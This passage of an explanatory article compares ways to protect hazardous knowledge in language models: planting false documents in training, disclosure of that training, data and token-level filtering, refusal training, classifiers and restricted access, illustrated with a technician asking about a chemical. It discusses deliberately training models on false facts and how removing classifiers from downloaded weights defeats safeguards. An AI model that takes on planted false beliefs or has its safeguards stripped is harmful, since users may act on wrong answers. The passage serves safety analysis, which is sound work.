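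The developer then has to decide whether to disclose the training. Wang and colleagues recommend telling both the public and the model when a widely used model has been trained this way, without necessarily revealing which facts are false. This is fairer to legitimate users, but it also alerts attackers that they should check the model's answers. Some attackers might give up because they can't tell which answers to trust, but legitimate users would have the same problem. For example, a parent who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to store together may be less likely to believe a true warning after reading that chatbots sometimes give false answers about dangerous chemicals.

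Wang and colleagues worry that language models may also lose trust, becoming less willing to accept true statements from people if they come to expect people to alter their beliefs. They note that current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false information, although nobody knows whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight. They advise caution about using the method outside research. Anthropic has since trained Claude models on synthetic documents in experiments aimed instead at reducing misaligned behavior.

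### Filters, refusals, classifiers and restricted access

Developers can protect hazardous knowledge in several ways without planting false facts, and they can combine these methods. The table shows how each method would affect the technician who asks at what temperature brellin breaks down.

| Measure | What the technician gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Possibly a poor guess, unless the model can look up the answer | The developer has to choose what to leave out before training |
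| Refusal training | A refusal, if the model treats the question as dangerous | The knowledge stays in the model |
| A classifier that checks questions or replies | The right answer or a refusal | It blocks some harmless questions and misses some dangerous ones |
| Restricted access | The right answer, once the provider has verified her | Verification takes time and may exclude people with good reasons to ask |
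| False documents | Possibly a convincing wrong answer | She may not find out that it is wrong |

Filtering has become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that evaluates individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long article on hospital sterilization contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter must keep or drop the whole article, but a token filter can target the paragraph. The paper reports that token filtering is effective, inexpensive and tolerant of imperfect labels. How well companies filter in practice is harder to tell. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

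Refusals and classifiers can be adjusted after training, and their mistakes are usually visible. Suppose one question in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless question in 1,000. For every question from an attacker, it also flags about 100 harmless ones. If the model refuses, the people who asked those harmless questions know to ask a pharmacist, a supplier or a colleague instead, but if it gives them a false answer meant to mislead attackers, they may act on it.

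Restricted access suits knowledge that professionals need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the hazardous information out of the model and putting it in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A verified technician would then get the real temperature, and the model wouldn't have it when talking to anyone else. This works only if the provider runs the model on its own computers. Once people can download the weights, the provider can't check who they are, and they can remove any classifier around the model. Filtering still offers some protection then, but it keeps the temperature from both the technician and the attacker.
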